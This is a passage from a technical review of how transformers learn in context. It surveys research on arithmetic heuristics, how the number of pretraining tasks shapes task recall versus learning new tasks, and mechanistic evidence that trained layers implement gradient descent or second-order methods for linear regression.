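The opposite possibility is that the model learned many narrow rules rather than a single procedure, and that together these rules give good answers on familiar problems. The best-known evidence that training can produce such rules comes from arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied how four language models, released between 2021 and 2024, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

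A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the middle and late layers then produce the answer there. In those layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) are enough for nearly all of the performance. Many of them respond to simple patterns, such as even numbers, certain digits or remainders. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules like these, and they call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

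Rough rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only the right answer, 158, satisfies all three.

To check that the models use these rules to answer, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and it usually fell less on other prompts. Failed prompts had more applicable neurons than successful ones, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the models' mistakes, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public snapshots from different stages of training, the collection of rules grew gradually, with no sign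 that it had replaced an earlier method.

These prompts contained no worked examples, so the study isn't about in-context learning. It is relevant here because addition has a short, general algorithm, and the models apparently learned something else during training. Nikankin and colleagues also note that their models process a number such as 226 as a single unit. Schoolbook addition works digit by digit, so a model that processes digits separately might learn a different method.

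Later studies disagree about how patchy the method is. Deng and colleagues, in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, support the patchwork view for multiplication. In their account, models first learn shortcuts that depend on few input symbols, then more complicated ones, but never the multiplication algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models add using a single method. They find that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on several circles, and that models add by rotating around these circles, like turning the hands of a clock. On a circle with ten marks, 6 sits at 216 degrees and 7 at 252. These angles add up to 468 degrees, a full turn plus 108, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 13. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 3 could therefore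 be one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics or part of the mechanism that reads the answer from the circle.

Some evidence also suggests that models reuse mechanisms across tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, it would first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. The study isolates 28 neurons that take part in this addition. A model that had learned only a patchwork of task-specific rules would more likely have separate rules for months and hours.

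Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, find that models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. But the successful run involved the same numbers, and its late layers already contain the answer, so the copied activity may simply carry that answer into the failed run. The experiment therefore shows where the model holds the answer but provides little evidence about how the model computed it.

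### What would tell a patchwork from an algorithm with a limited range?

A transformer that learned a learning algorithm and one that didn't would both do well on familiar problems and badly on unfamiliar ones, so another failure outside the pretraining range won't distinguish them. More useful evidence comes from testing the model on problems within that range that were left out of pretraining, examining the form of its wrong answers, and deliberately disabling parts of it.

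An algorithm with a limited range should work throughout that range, whereas a patchwork can fail anywhere. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the same 2,520 multiplications in three formats, all with results below 1,000. It solved 97 per cent of them when they were written as code, 75 per cent as symbols and 65 per cent as word problems. Numbers of this size are within its range, so its method has gaps, or at least the model doesn't always get from the prompt to the method. The equivalent test for regression would be to search for ordinary-looking prompts on which the network fails badly, since an average error can hide them.

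Wrong answers are informative because an algorithm determines those too. Least squares and ridge regression are both additive. If three prompts have the same inputs, and the outputs in the third are the sums of those in the first two, the third prediction is the sum of the first two predictions. In the one-variable case, doubling the output from 0.5 to 1 doubles ridge regression's estimate from 0.4 to 0.8, but the estimate from the predictor with two stored slopes rises only from 0.96 to 0.999.

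This test adds little on familiar prompts, since any accurate network passes it. It is more useful on prompts the network gets wrong. A network that runs least squares on ten of the 20 dimensions gives wrong answers to tasks from the other ten, but those answers are still additive, and their average size follows the 1.34 · sin²θ formula. There is no reason to expect a patchwork of rules to meet either condition. Hill and colleagues found that the error rises gradually as a task moves out of the familiar subspace. That is consistent with a limited algorithm, but enough overlapping rules would also produce a smooth curve, so the numerical prediction is the better test.

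Deliberate damage should also have different effects, because removing one rule from a patchwork hurts the cases that rule covers, while damaging a shared step hurts everything that depends on it. Nikankin and colleagues' results only partly fit the first pattern, because the model still answered most prompts correctly after losing a rule. Such experiments need a control, since any damage might reduce accuracy. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), removing a single learned direction from a network's activations raised its loss on unfamiliar tasks by up to 0.28 nats (a standard unit of prediction error), while removing random directions as a control had almost no effect.

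If many different patchworks fit the same pretraining data, networks with different random starting points should learn different ones. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) reports that its models' weights instead show the same patterns when averaged over ten runs and under moderate noise. But the standard transformers of Garg and colleagues differed greatly from run to run on scaled inputs.

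The two possibilities may be compatible. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests rival explanations of how models judge which of two quantities is larger. It cautions that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model and that its methods do not single out one algorithm.

A network is unlikely to solve regression in 20 dimensions with a collection of narrow rules that each produce a whole answer, because a single input can lie in any of about a million orthants and a prompt contains dozens of inputs. Multiplying two numbers is a much smaller problem, and a few dozen narrow rules could approximate it well over a limited range. A network could therefore follow the overall steps of a general algorithm while using narrow rules for each multiplication. If so, its failures on scaled prompts should depend on how large the intermediate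 values get, and hardly at all on which task the prompt contains.

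## When does pretraining produce task recall, and when a learner of new tasks?

Pretraining can produce either task recall or a learner of new tasks, depending largely on the number and spread of the pretraining tasks. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the architecture the same and change only the tasks.

### From a stored list to ridge regression

Raventós and colleagues drew a list of weight vectors for functions of 8 variables before training. Every pretraining prompt used a vector from the list, with fresh inputs and noise. Their main network had 8 layers and trained on 128 million prompts of up to 16 examples each. They compared its predictions with those of task recall, which is the best method for tasks on the list, and ridge regression, which is the best for new tasks.

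With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the network matched task recall, so it did very well on the listed tasks and badly on new ones. As the list grew, both the network and the recall formula approached ridge regression, but the network needed far fewer tasks to get close. With 32,768 tasks, the network was as accurate as ridge regression on new tasks, while the recall formula was still much less accurate. This held even for new tasks halfway between two listed ones, where recall should be at its worst.

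Accuracy changes gradually with the number of pretraining tasks, without an obvious threshold, but Raventós and colleagues found one by training the network on more prompts per task. The extra training moved its predictions towards task recall when there were few tasks and towards ridge regression when there were many. The switch came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether they enlarged the batches or trained for more steps. Even with 32,768 tasks, the network received about 3,900 prompts per task, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

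A smaller, 4-layer network switched from recalling pretraining tasks to learning new ones at somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 pretraining tasks. When it was trained on few tasks, its predictions first approached those of ridge regression, then moved back towards recall. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the training time before this reversal. With more than 1,024 tasks, the predictions did not reverse within 2 million training steps.

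Limited storage can't be the whole explanation for the threshold. The main network has about eight times as many parameters as the small one and a threshold about eight times as high, which suggests a storage limit, but widening the main network further didn't change the threshold. The threshold also grew only in proportion to the number of variables, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 variables to 2¹⁶ for 32, while the number of stored vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

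Raventós and colleagues call the network's behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian". This is true only with respect to the tasks it was trained on, because ridge regression is itself a Bayesian predictor. The network learns new tasks because it does not reach the lowest possible training loss.

When Raventós and colleagues drew the list of training tasks from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal one, the network approached the best predictor for that distribution rather than defaulting to ridge regression. It had learned the distribution from a finite sample of tasks. That makes it a learner of new tasks, but these results alone fit a specialised learner as well as a general-purpose one.

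### Leaving out part of the sphere

Goddard and colleagues left a whole region of tasks out of pretraining, whereas a longer list adds more tasks of the same kind. Each task was a weight vector with 10 entries and length 1, and so a point on a sphere. They drew the pretraining tasks only from a cap around a fixed vector v, meaning all points within some angle φ of v. A cap with φ = 90° is half the sphere, and φ = 180° is all of it. They trained 12 networks, with φ from 15° to 180°, on prompts of up to 50 examples, and tested each on tasks at every distance from v.

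Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. With caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same for all tasks on the sphere, including those almost opposite v. With output noise of variance 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

In 10 dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94 per cent of the sphere, because most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the equator. But this near-complete coverage can't be the reason for the change at that angle, because Goddard and colleagues also found the change near 120° in 3 dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75 per cent.

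The optimal Bayesian predictor for the cap could not do what these networks did, because its prior is zero outside the cap and no examples can lead it to a vector there. Given many examples of a task outside the cap, it can at best converge to the closest vector inside the cap. If the cap ends at 120° and the task lies at 175°, that vector is 55° away, which leaves a squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

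The networks avoid this failure because they never learned the edge of the cap precisely. Learning it would have done little to reduce the training loss. Ten noiseless examples determine the task, so with ten or more, least squares and the Bayesian predictor give the same answers inside the cap. Knowing the edge helps only on shorter prompts, and only a little if the cap is wide. When outputs are noisy, knowing the edge still helps on longer prompts, which may be why the change then requires a wider cap.

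Specialising helps when the cap is narrow. With a 15° cap, a network could ignore the examples, always use v, and have an error below 0.07. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares on short prompts with tasks from inside the cap. The 15° network did worse than least squares on long prompts, so its specialisation was a disadvantage even on some prompts with familiar tasks.

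### Why a cap can succeed where a subspace fails

Hill and colleagues restricted the pretraining tasks to a subspace, and their networks failed on tasks at right angles to it. Unlike that subspace, even a narrow cap contains vectors with components in every dimension.

Suppose a network's predictions are additive, like those of least squares. In 10 dimensions, if it is right for ten independent weight vectors, it is right for all of them, because every other vector is a combination of those ten. Any cap contains ten independent vectors, so a network that is right throughout a cap is right everywhere. In two dimensions, for example, a narrow cap might contain (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The task (−1, 0), on the opposite side of the circle, is the first vector with its sign reversed. Vectors from a subspace, however, combine only into other vectors in the same subspace, so success there implies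 nothing about tasks outside it.

A 15° cap isn't enough, although by this argument it should be. Tasks at 175° are tasks at 5° with the sign reversed, and tasks at 5° lie inside every cap in the experiment. A network could therefore solve the 175° tasks by reversing its answer whenever the outputs in the prompt changed sign. The networks trained on narrow caps evidently don't do this, presumably because they rely on v as a default.

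A wider cap makes any default less useful. At 120°, the component of the weight vector along v ranges from −0.5 to 1 in pretraining, and every other component takes its full range, so the network has to infer all ten from the examples. For a task missing from pretraining, it only has to extend the range of one component, from −0.5 down to −1. When the pretraining tasks instead lie in a subspace, the missing components are zero in all of them, so the best method for those tasks ignores these components.

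Goddard and colleagues suggest a similar reason: the dot product, the natural measure of similarity between linear tasks, is zero for tasks at right angles. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* defines diversity through low-dimensional subspaces and also finds that enough of it lets a model handle regions with zero probability in pretraining. A gap in the pretraining tasks therefore doesn't prevent generalization by itself, but it matters whether the remaining tasks require the network to use every direction.

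### Three regimes from 480 networks

Goddard and colleagues then varied the angle and the number of tasks together. They combined 12 angles with 10 list lengths, from 4 to 2,048 tasks, and trained four networks for each combination. Counting a normalised error below 0.01 as success, they found three regimes:

| Pretraining tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks opposite the cap | Best explanation |
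|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Fails | Fails | Task recall |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails | Specialised learner |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds | General-purpose learner, within linear functions |

The boundary for tasks opposite the cap runs diagonally, so the outcome depends on both the angle and the number of tasks. Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers all changed at about the same angle. Goddard and colleagues found similar changes at about 135° when the outputs were yes-or-no labels. When each task was a small neural network, the change came at 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the network's weights.

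Success with 2,048 tasks doesn't contradict the much higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Goddard and colleagues checked whether the error was low at the end of training, but didn't test whether further training would have moved the network back towards recall.

### Four strategies for the same sequence

Recall and learning can each take more than one form. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences of states where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and pretraining used between 4 and 2,048 chains. The prompt is a sequence from one chain, and each step in it serves as an example of which state tends to follow another.

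The network can use the prompt to identify a chain from pretraining, which is task recall, or estimate the probabilities from the prompt alone, which Park and colleagues call inference. For either purpose it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. Inference from pairs estimates the probability that state j follows state i as

(1 + number of steps from i to j) / (k + number of steps from i)

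where k is the number of possible states. For a small example, take two states and the prompt A B A B A B A. Suppose pretraining contained two chains, one that switches state with probability 0.9 at every step and one that switches with probability 0.5. The strategies then disagree about the chance that B comes next:

| Strategy | Reasoning | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from single states | B makes up 3 of the 7 states | 0.43 |
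| Recall from single states | Both chains spend half their time in B, so the counts can't separate them | 0.70 |
| Inference from pairs | B followed A 3 times out of 3, so (1 + 3) / (2 + 3) | 0.80 |
| Recall from pairs | The first chain fits far better | 0.89 |

To find out which strategy a network was using, Park and colleagues shuffled the states in the prompt, which preserves how often each state appears but destroys the information in pairs of consecutive states. They also checked whether the network's estimated probabilities on a new chain were closer to the pretraining chains than to a random set of other chains. A weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly, so a network can be partway between recall and inference.

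When pretraining contained few chains, the network relied on recall. In one comparison after 839 training steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly once pretraining contained 64 chains. With 128 chains, the network began inferring from pairs after about 600 steps, but then its error began to rise again, only on new chains, as it went back to recall.

Prompt length also matters. A short sequence may be enough to identify one of 64 chains, whereas a new chain with ten states has 90 free probabilities to estimate. Recall therefore has an advantage on short prompts from familiar chains, and its disadvantage on new chains grows as the prompt gets longer.

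A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains for inference from pairs, sixteen times as many as before. Park and colleagues think the wider network learned to recall chains faster. With only two possible states, inference from pairs almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. But a two-state chain has just two free probabilities, so 2,048 stored chains would typically include one within about 0.01 of any new chain, and recall would be nearly as good as learning, as it was for regression with two variables.

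### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already reported such a decline in image classification. Each prompt showed eight labeled drawings of handwritten characters, followed by a query. Three of the eight were other drawings of the query's character. Every character kept the same label throughout pretraining, so the network could either find the label in the prompt or memorize it.

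The test for in-context learning relabelled the characters as 0 or 1 at random in each prompt, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose during training and then fell again, while the training loss kept decreasing. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

More classes of character slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven distribution in which some classes were common and many were rare. Extra depth had no consistent effect. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline for the length of the runs, but too strong a penalty brought it back. The decline was gentler in wider networks, which is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' finding that width favours recall. The two tasks differ in many ways, so neither result can safely be generalized to the effect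 of width on other tasks.

Singh and colleagues did not test language models, but they suggest that the variety and uneven frequencies of natural language may have delayed any decline in their in-context learning.

In-context learning can fade during training even when it solves the training task perfectly well, which seems odd. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a smaller version with two labelled characters per prompt. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy, using memorised labels only to choose between the two labels in the prompt. When they swapped those two labels, the network followed the prompt early in training but followed its memory later.

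The hybrid strategy and in-context learning share some of their mechanisms, so the slow development of the hybrid strategy helps in-context learning to appear at all. In-context learning persisted when the matching character in the prompt was the same drawing as the query. This supports an idea from the 2023 paper that memorised labels end up with a slightly lower loss because attention matches different drawings imperfectly.

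The same pattern appears in regression. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that transformers pretrained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and then specialise in those tasks. One might expect a slow learner to do the opposite, memorising first and generalising later.

### Fit against complexity

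*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* proposes a single explanation for both the threshold and the fading. Task recall fits the pretraining data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. The proposal treats pretraining as a gradual weighing of these two considerations. After T training steps, the log-odds in favour of recall are

η = γ T^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is the difference in average loss on the pretraining tasks, positive when recall does better, and ΔK is the penalty for recall's extra complexity. The constant γ sets how much the loss counts, and α makes each further training step count for less than the one before. The network's prediction is then a blend,

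prediction = s · (recall) + (1 − s) · (general method), with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Early in training, T is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the general method has the larger share. As T grows, the first term increases until it outweighs the penalty. With γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10, η is −5 after 2,500 steps, and recall has a share of under 1 per cent. The two strategies have equal shares after 10,000 steps, and recall has over 99 per cent after 22,500 steps.

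Setting η to zero gives the time of the changeover:

T* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

A longer list of tasks takes more storage, which raises ΔK, and brings recall closer to the general method, which lowers ΔL. If ΔK doubles and ΔL halves in the example, the changeover moves from 10,000 steps to 160,000. If ΔL falls to almost nothing, the changeover may never come within any practical amount of training, which would look like a threshold.

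To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each strategy as a program, compressed the code and its stored data, and took the smallest file size. The penalty ΔK depends on these sizes raised to a power β. They fitted α, β and γ to some of the training runs and then predicted the networks' outputs, including in conditions they hadn't used for fitting. They did this for linear regression, image-like classification and a simplified version of the Markov task, in 72 sets of 11 runs each. For regression, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the outputs on average. For classification, its predictions matched the networks' outputs 92 per cent of the time. The correlation between the predicted and measured shares of recall was at least 0.98 in all three settings.

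That is a very good fit for three adjustable numbers, but it is better evidence for the shape of the changeover than for its cause, because file size is only a rough measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to learn. In three classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the general method's code size by five to get a good fit. Carroll and colleagues reached a similar explanation by a different route and measured complexity in the trained networks themselves, so the idea doesn't rest on file sizes alone.

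The formula also leads to a disagreement with Raventós and colleagues, who found that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports regression networks that got closer to both predictors during training, but closer to recall faster, and predicts that they would eventually return to recall. But its main examples have 256 and 512 tasks, well below the thresholds reported by Raventós and colleagues, who would also expect a return to recall with so few tasks. The examples therefore don't refute the original claim, although no finite training run could prove it either.

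### A race and a limit on storage

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They returned to Markov chains with ten states and found two thresholds instead of one:

- **Below about 94 chains**, the network goes over to recall without ever learning to infer new chains from pairs.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000 chains**, it learns to infer new chains first and switches to recall later.
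- **Above about 7,000 chains**, it should keep the general method however long training lasts.

The lower threshold depends on whether the network learns the general method or recall first. The general method takes about the same time to learn however many chains there are, while recall takes longer as the number of chains grows. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. The slowdown didn't change the network's ability to represent that method, so the outcome depended on timing. When they sped up recall by telling the network which chain each prompt came from, the threshold rose tenfold.

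The upper threshold seems to come from networks' limited capacity to store and retrieve chains. Gibson and colleagues couldn't observe the threshold directly, since that would take endless training. They estimated it at about 7,000 chains from the training time before recall takes over, which grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)² for K chains. By this formula, the general method would last about 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorise, put the limit at about 5,000.

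Other theoretical models support parts of this account. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents made from a limited number of topics. Above a threshold of diversity, training first produces an in-context solution, which later gives way to one specialised in the training topics. The in-context solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, the training loss always falls during training, but the test loss rises when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

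### The same architecture gives both answers

A transformer's ability to learn new tasks in context is weak evidence that another transformer, pretrained on different data, can do the same. Even transformers pretrained on the same data may differ. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random seeds on 94 chains, which is at the lower threshold. Some developed the general method early, and others had not developed it after 50,000 steps.

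Garg and colleagues' main experiment favoured a learner about as much as possible. Every prompt had a new weight vector, so the network had no fixed list to recall, and recall never gains an advantage in the trade-off formula. Their success therefore shows what a transformer can learn when pretraining does not reward recall.

The run by Garg and colleagues with 10,000 weight vectors is weaker evidence of learning new tasks than it looked. For 20 variables, the results of Raventós and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere above 32,000 training tasks, and networks below it can do well on new tasks for a long time before they start recalling the training tasks instead. Garg and colleagues used a larger network and no noise, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, training their network for much longer on the same 10,000 tasks should make it worse at new ones, even as its training loss improves.

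## What do the weights and activations show?

Three kinds of evidence bear on how a network learns from its prompt. A construction proves that a transformer with suitable weights would run a given algorithm. A behavioural match shows that a trained network gives the same answers as the algorithm. Mechanistic evidence shows that parts of the trained network carry out the algorithm's steps. Only mechanistic evidence bears directly on whether training put the algorithm into the weights, and it is the hardest to get. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, by Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), contains some evidence of all three kinds.

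### Weights set by hand

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a single transformer layer can copy numbers between positions, multiply them, divide them, or add them in fixed proportions. A short chain of such layers performs one step of gradient descent. Ridge regression is harder because its formula contains a matrix inverse. But each new example x changes the matrix A only a little, and the Sherman–Morrison formula corrects the old inverse without starting again:

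(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

This takes only multiplication, subtraction and division by a single number. Their theorem covers one such correction, and further layers could make the corrections for the remaining examples.

A much simpler construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It needs only one layer of linear attention for a whole step of gradient descent. Take the toy prompt 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, with 10 as the query and 30 as the right answer:

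1. Each position holds an input together with its output, so the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6). The query's output slot starts at zero, which gives (10, 0).
2. The layer scores each example by multiplying its input by the query's input. The scores are 10 and 20.
3. It reverses the sign of each example's output and multiplies by the score, which gives −3 × 10 = −30 and −6 × 20 = −120.
4. It adds these up, multiplies the sum by a fixed step size, here 0.1, and puts the result, −15, into the query's output slot.
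5. It updates the examples in the same way, so their outputs fall from 3 to 1.5 and from 6 to 3.
6. The final readout reverses the sign in the query's slot and predicts 15.

One step of gradient descent from a slope of zero would have given a slope of 1.5 and therefore the same prediction. The layer subtracts the part of each output that this slope explains and leaves the remainder for the next layer, without ever storing the slope itself. A second identical layer raises the prediction to 22.5 and a third to 26.25, halving the remaining error each time. The step size is fixed in the weights, so it can't adapt to the prompt, and if the inputs are too large, the error grows with each layer.

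Theorists have constructed weights that let transformers run many other algorithms. According to *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), Bai and colleagues (2023) gave constructions for least squares, ridge regression and the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Bai and colleagues also showed that a transformer can choose between algorithms, for example by picking the ridge penalty with the lowest validation error. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how two layers of linear attention can perform one step of Newton's method for inverting a matrix.

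These proofs show only what transformers could do, which is a great deal, including nearest-neighbour lookup. Training may never produce the necessary weights. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, an Alignment Forum post by Blaine, who runs AI Safety Tokyo, mentions a 2022 case in which researchers built a transformer that performs correct logical inference but found that training did not produce it.

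Trained networks can also work with smaller vectors than the constructions require. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for ridge regression has to store a square matrix at a single position, which takes 256 numbers for 16 variables. Their trained networks came close to ridge regression with vectors of only 32 numbers, so the networks can't have been following that construction as written.

### When training finds the construction

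Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds their construction. They trained a single layer of linear attention on functions of 10 variables, with 10 examples and a new weight vector in each prompt, and compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. The two made almost identical predictions, even on inputs and weight vectors of unusual size, where both became inaccurate.

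Matching outputs don't prove that two layers do the same calculation, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a rescaling that leaves the layer's outputs unchanged, the trained weights showed the same pattern as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer that worked just as well, which would be unlikely if the two layers did different calculations.

This is excellent mechanistic evidence about a network that could implement very few algorithms. A theorem by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than a gradient step when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Training therefore found the best option available to this layer, but it did not select gradient descent over ridge regression or least squares, because the layer cannot compute either.

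The layer also received each input and output joined in one position, whereas ordinary prompts list them separately. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network learned to join them itself. Its first layer copied each output to the position of its input, much as the earlier head of an induction head pair copies a token, and the network then matched only one step of gradient descent. Training took about ten times as long and worked only when the first layer used ordinary softmax attention.

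Deeper linear-attention networks did better than the same number of gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant that they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

Here the columns of X are the example inputs, and γ is a small number. The rule shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and γ is 0.1. After one step the totals are 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. Gradient descent works faster when the inputs are spread more evenly across directions.

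A two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers again matched GD++ almost perfectly, in its weights as well as its outputs. Matching a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer required fitting a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The outputs then matched, but averaging the network's weights with the constructed ones made it perform worse, so the evidence for five layers is mainly behavioural.

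### Gradient descent or a faster method?

Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm that best matches a network's predictions depends on the network's depth. On noiseless functions of 8 variables, one-layer networks most resembled a single gradient step, though not very closely. Networks with two to four layers were most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The networks seem to predict as well as their size allows.

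Networks of the size that Garg and colleagues used may improve their predictions too quickly across layers to be using gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the same 12-layer design on the same 20-variable task. They then froze the network and trained a new readout for each layer to measure how good a prediction they could extract there. The predictions improved from layer to layer, so the researchers compared the rate of improvement with that of known algorithms.

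Their main candidate was the iterative version of Newton's method. It keeps a running estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX, with the example inputs now as the rows of X, and improves it by

M ← 2M − MSM

The estimated weight vector is MXᵀy. In the toy prompt, S is 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy is 1 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. Starting from M = 0.1, the next values are 0.15 and 0.1875, on the way to 1/5. Multiplying each by 15 and by the query gives these predictions:

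| | Start | After 1 more round | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 15 | 22.5 | 26.25 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| Newton's method | 15 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 29.9995 |

Gradient descent halves the relative error at each step, while Newton's method squares it. In this example, k steps of Newton's method achieve as much as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent.

Between the third and ninth layers, each layer of the trained network made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. Fu and colleagues also tested inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, with new directions for every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these inputs, but the network still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on ordinary inputs.

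This is good evidence that the network doesn't run one step of plain gradient descent per layer, but weaker evidence that it runs Newton's method. Fu and colleagues found that BFGS, another fast method, fits in the same way, and they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for the spread of the inputs. They also prove that a transformer can run k rounds of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. The trained network has 12 layers, which would allow only four rounds under that construction, so it must do something else.

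They add in a footnote that later work found a variant of gradient descent that is just as fast because it approximates the inverse implicitly. GD++ also corrects for the spread of the inputs, so the disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than the two papers' titles suggest.

A readout trained on each layer finds the best prediction that can be extracted from that layer, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that prediction. Blaine expresses a similar doubt about the tuned lens, which trains a readout for each layer of a language model. Layer-by-layer readouts do distinguish between architectures, though. In LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, the predictions did not improve across layers, and they fitted recent examples better than earlier ones.

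### Can a probe find the weight vector?

If a network estimates w on the way to its answer, its activations should contain the estimate. Akyürek and colleagues searched for it with probes, small networks that they trained to recover a chosen quantity from the activations of a frozen transformer. In a task with four variables, they probed for the least-squares weight vector and for the vector Xᵀy, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need early in the calculation.

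The probes recovered both quantities. Xᵀy became readable at around layer 7 and the weight vector at around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. Neither was readable from the input layer, so the probes weren't solving the regression problem themselves. The probes did significantly worse on a control transformer that was trained on a single fixed weight vector and so never had to learn from the prompt.

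Probes with a hidden layer worked better than linear ones, so the network encodes these quantities in a more complicated way than the constructions do. A nonlinear probe may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, given Xᵀy and some information about the inputs, it might be able to approximate w. Probing also can't show whether the network uses the quantities a probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the encoded quantity and check whether the prediction changes to match.

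### A two-layer network that may divide

Fitting a straight line to points with one input variable has an exact solution that fits on one line. For the query u it is

ŷ = ȳ + (C / V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the outputs. Linear attention can multiply and add, so it can calculate everything here except the division by V. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, makes layer normalisation do the division, an idea from Akyürek and colleagues. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries. If two entries are V and −V and the others are tiny, the standard deviation is proportional to V, so an entry containing C becomes a multiple of C/V.

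The constructed network has two layers and works with vectors of four numbers. Its first layer finds the averages and subtracts them, and its second calculates C and V and divides. Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size on prompts with 50 noisy examples, using the least-squares answers as targets instead of the actual outputs. A penalty on the output weights encouraged a simple solution.

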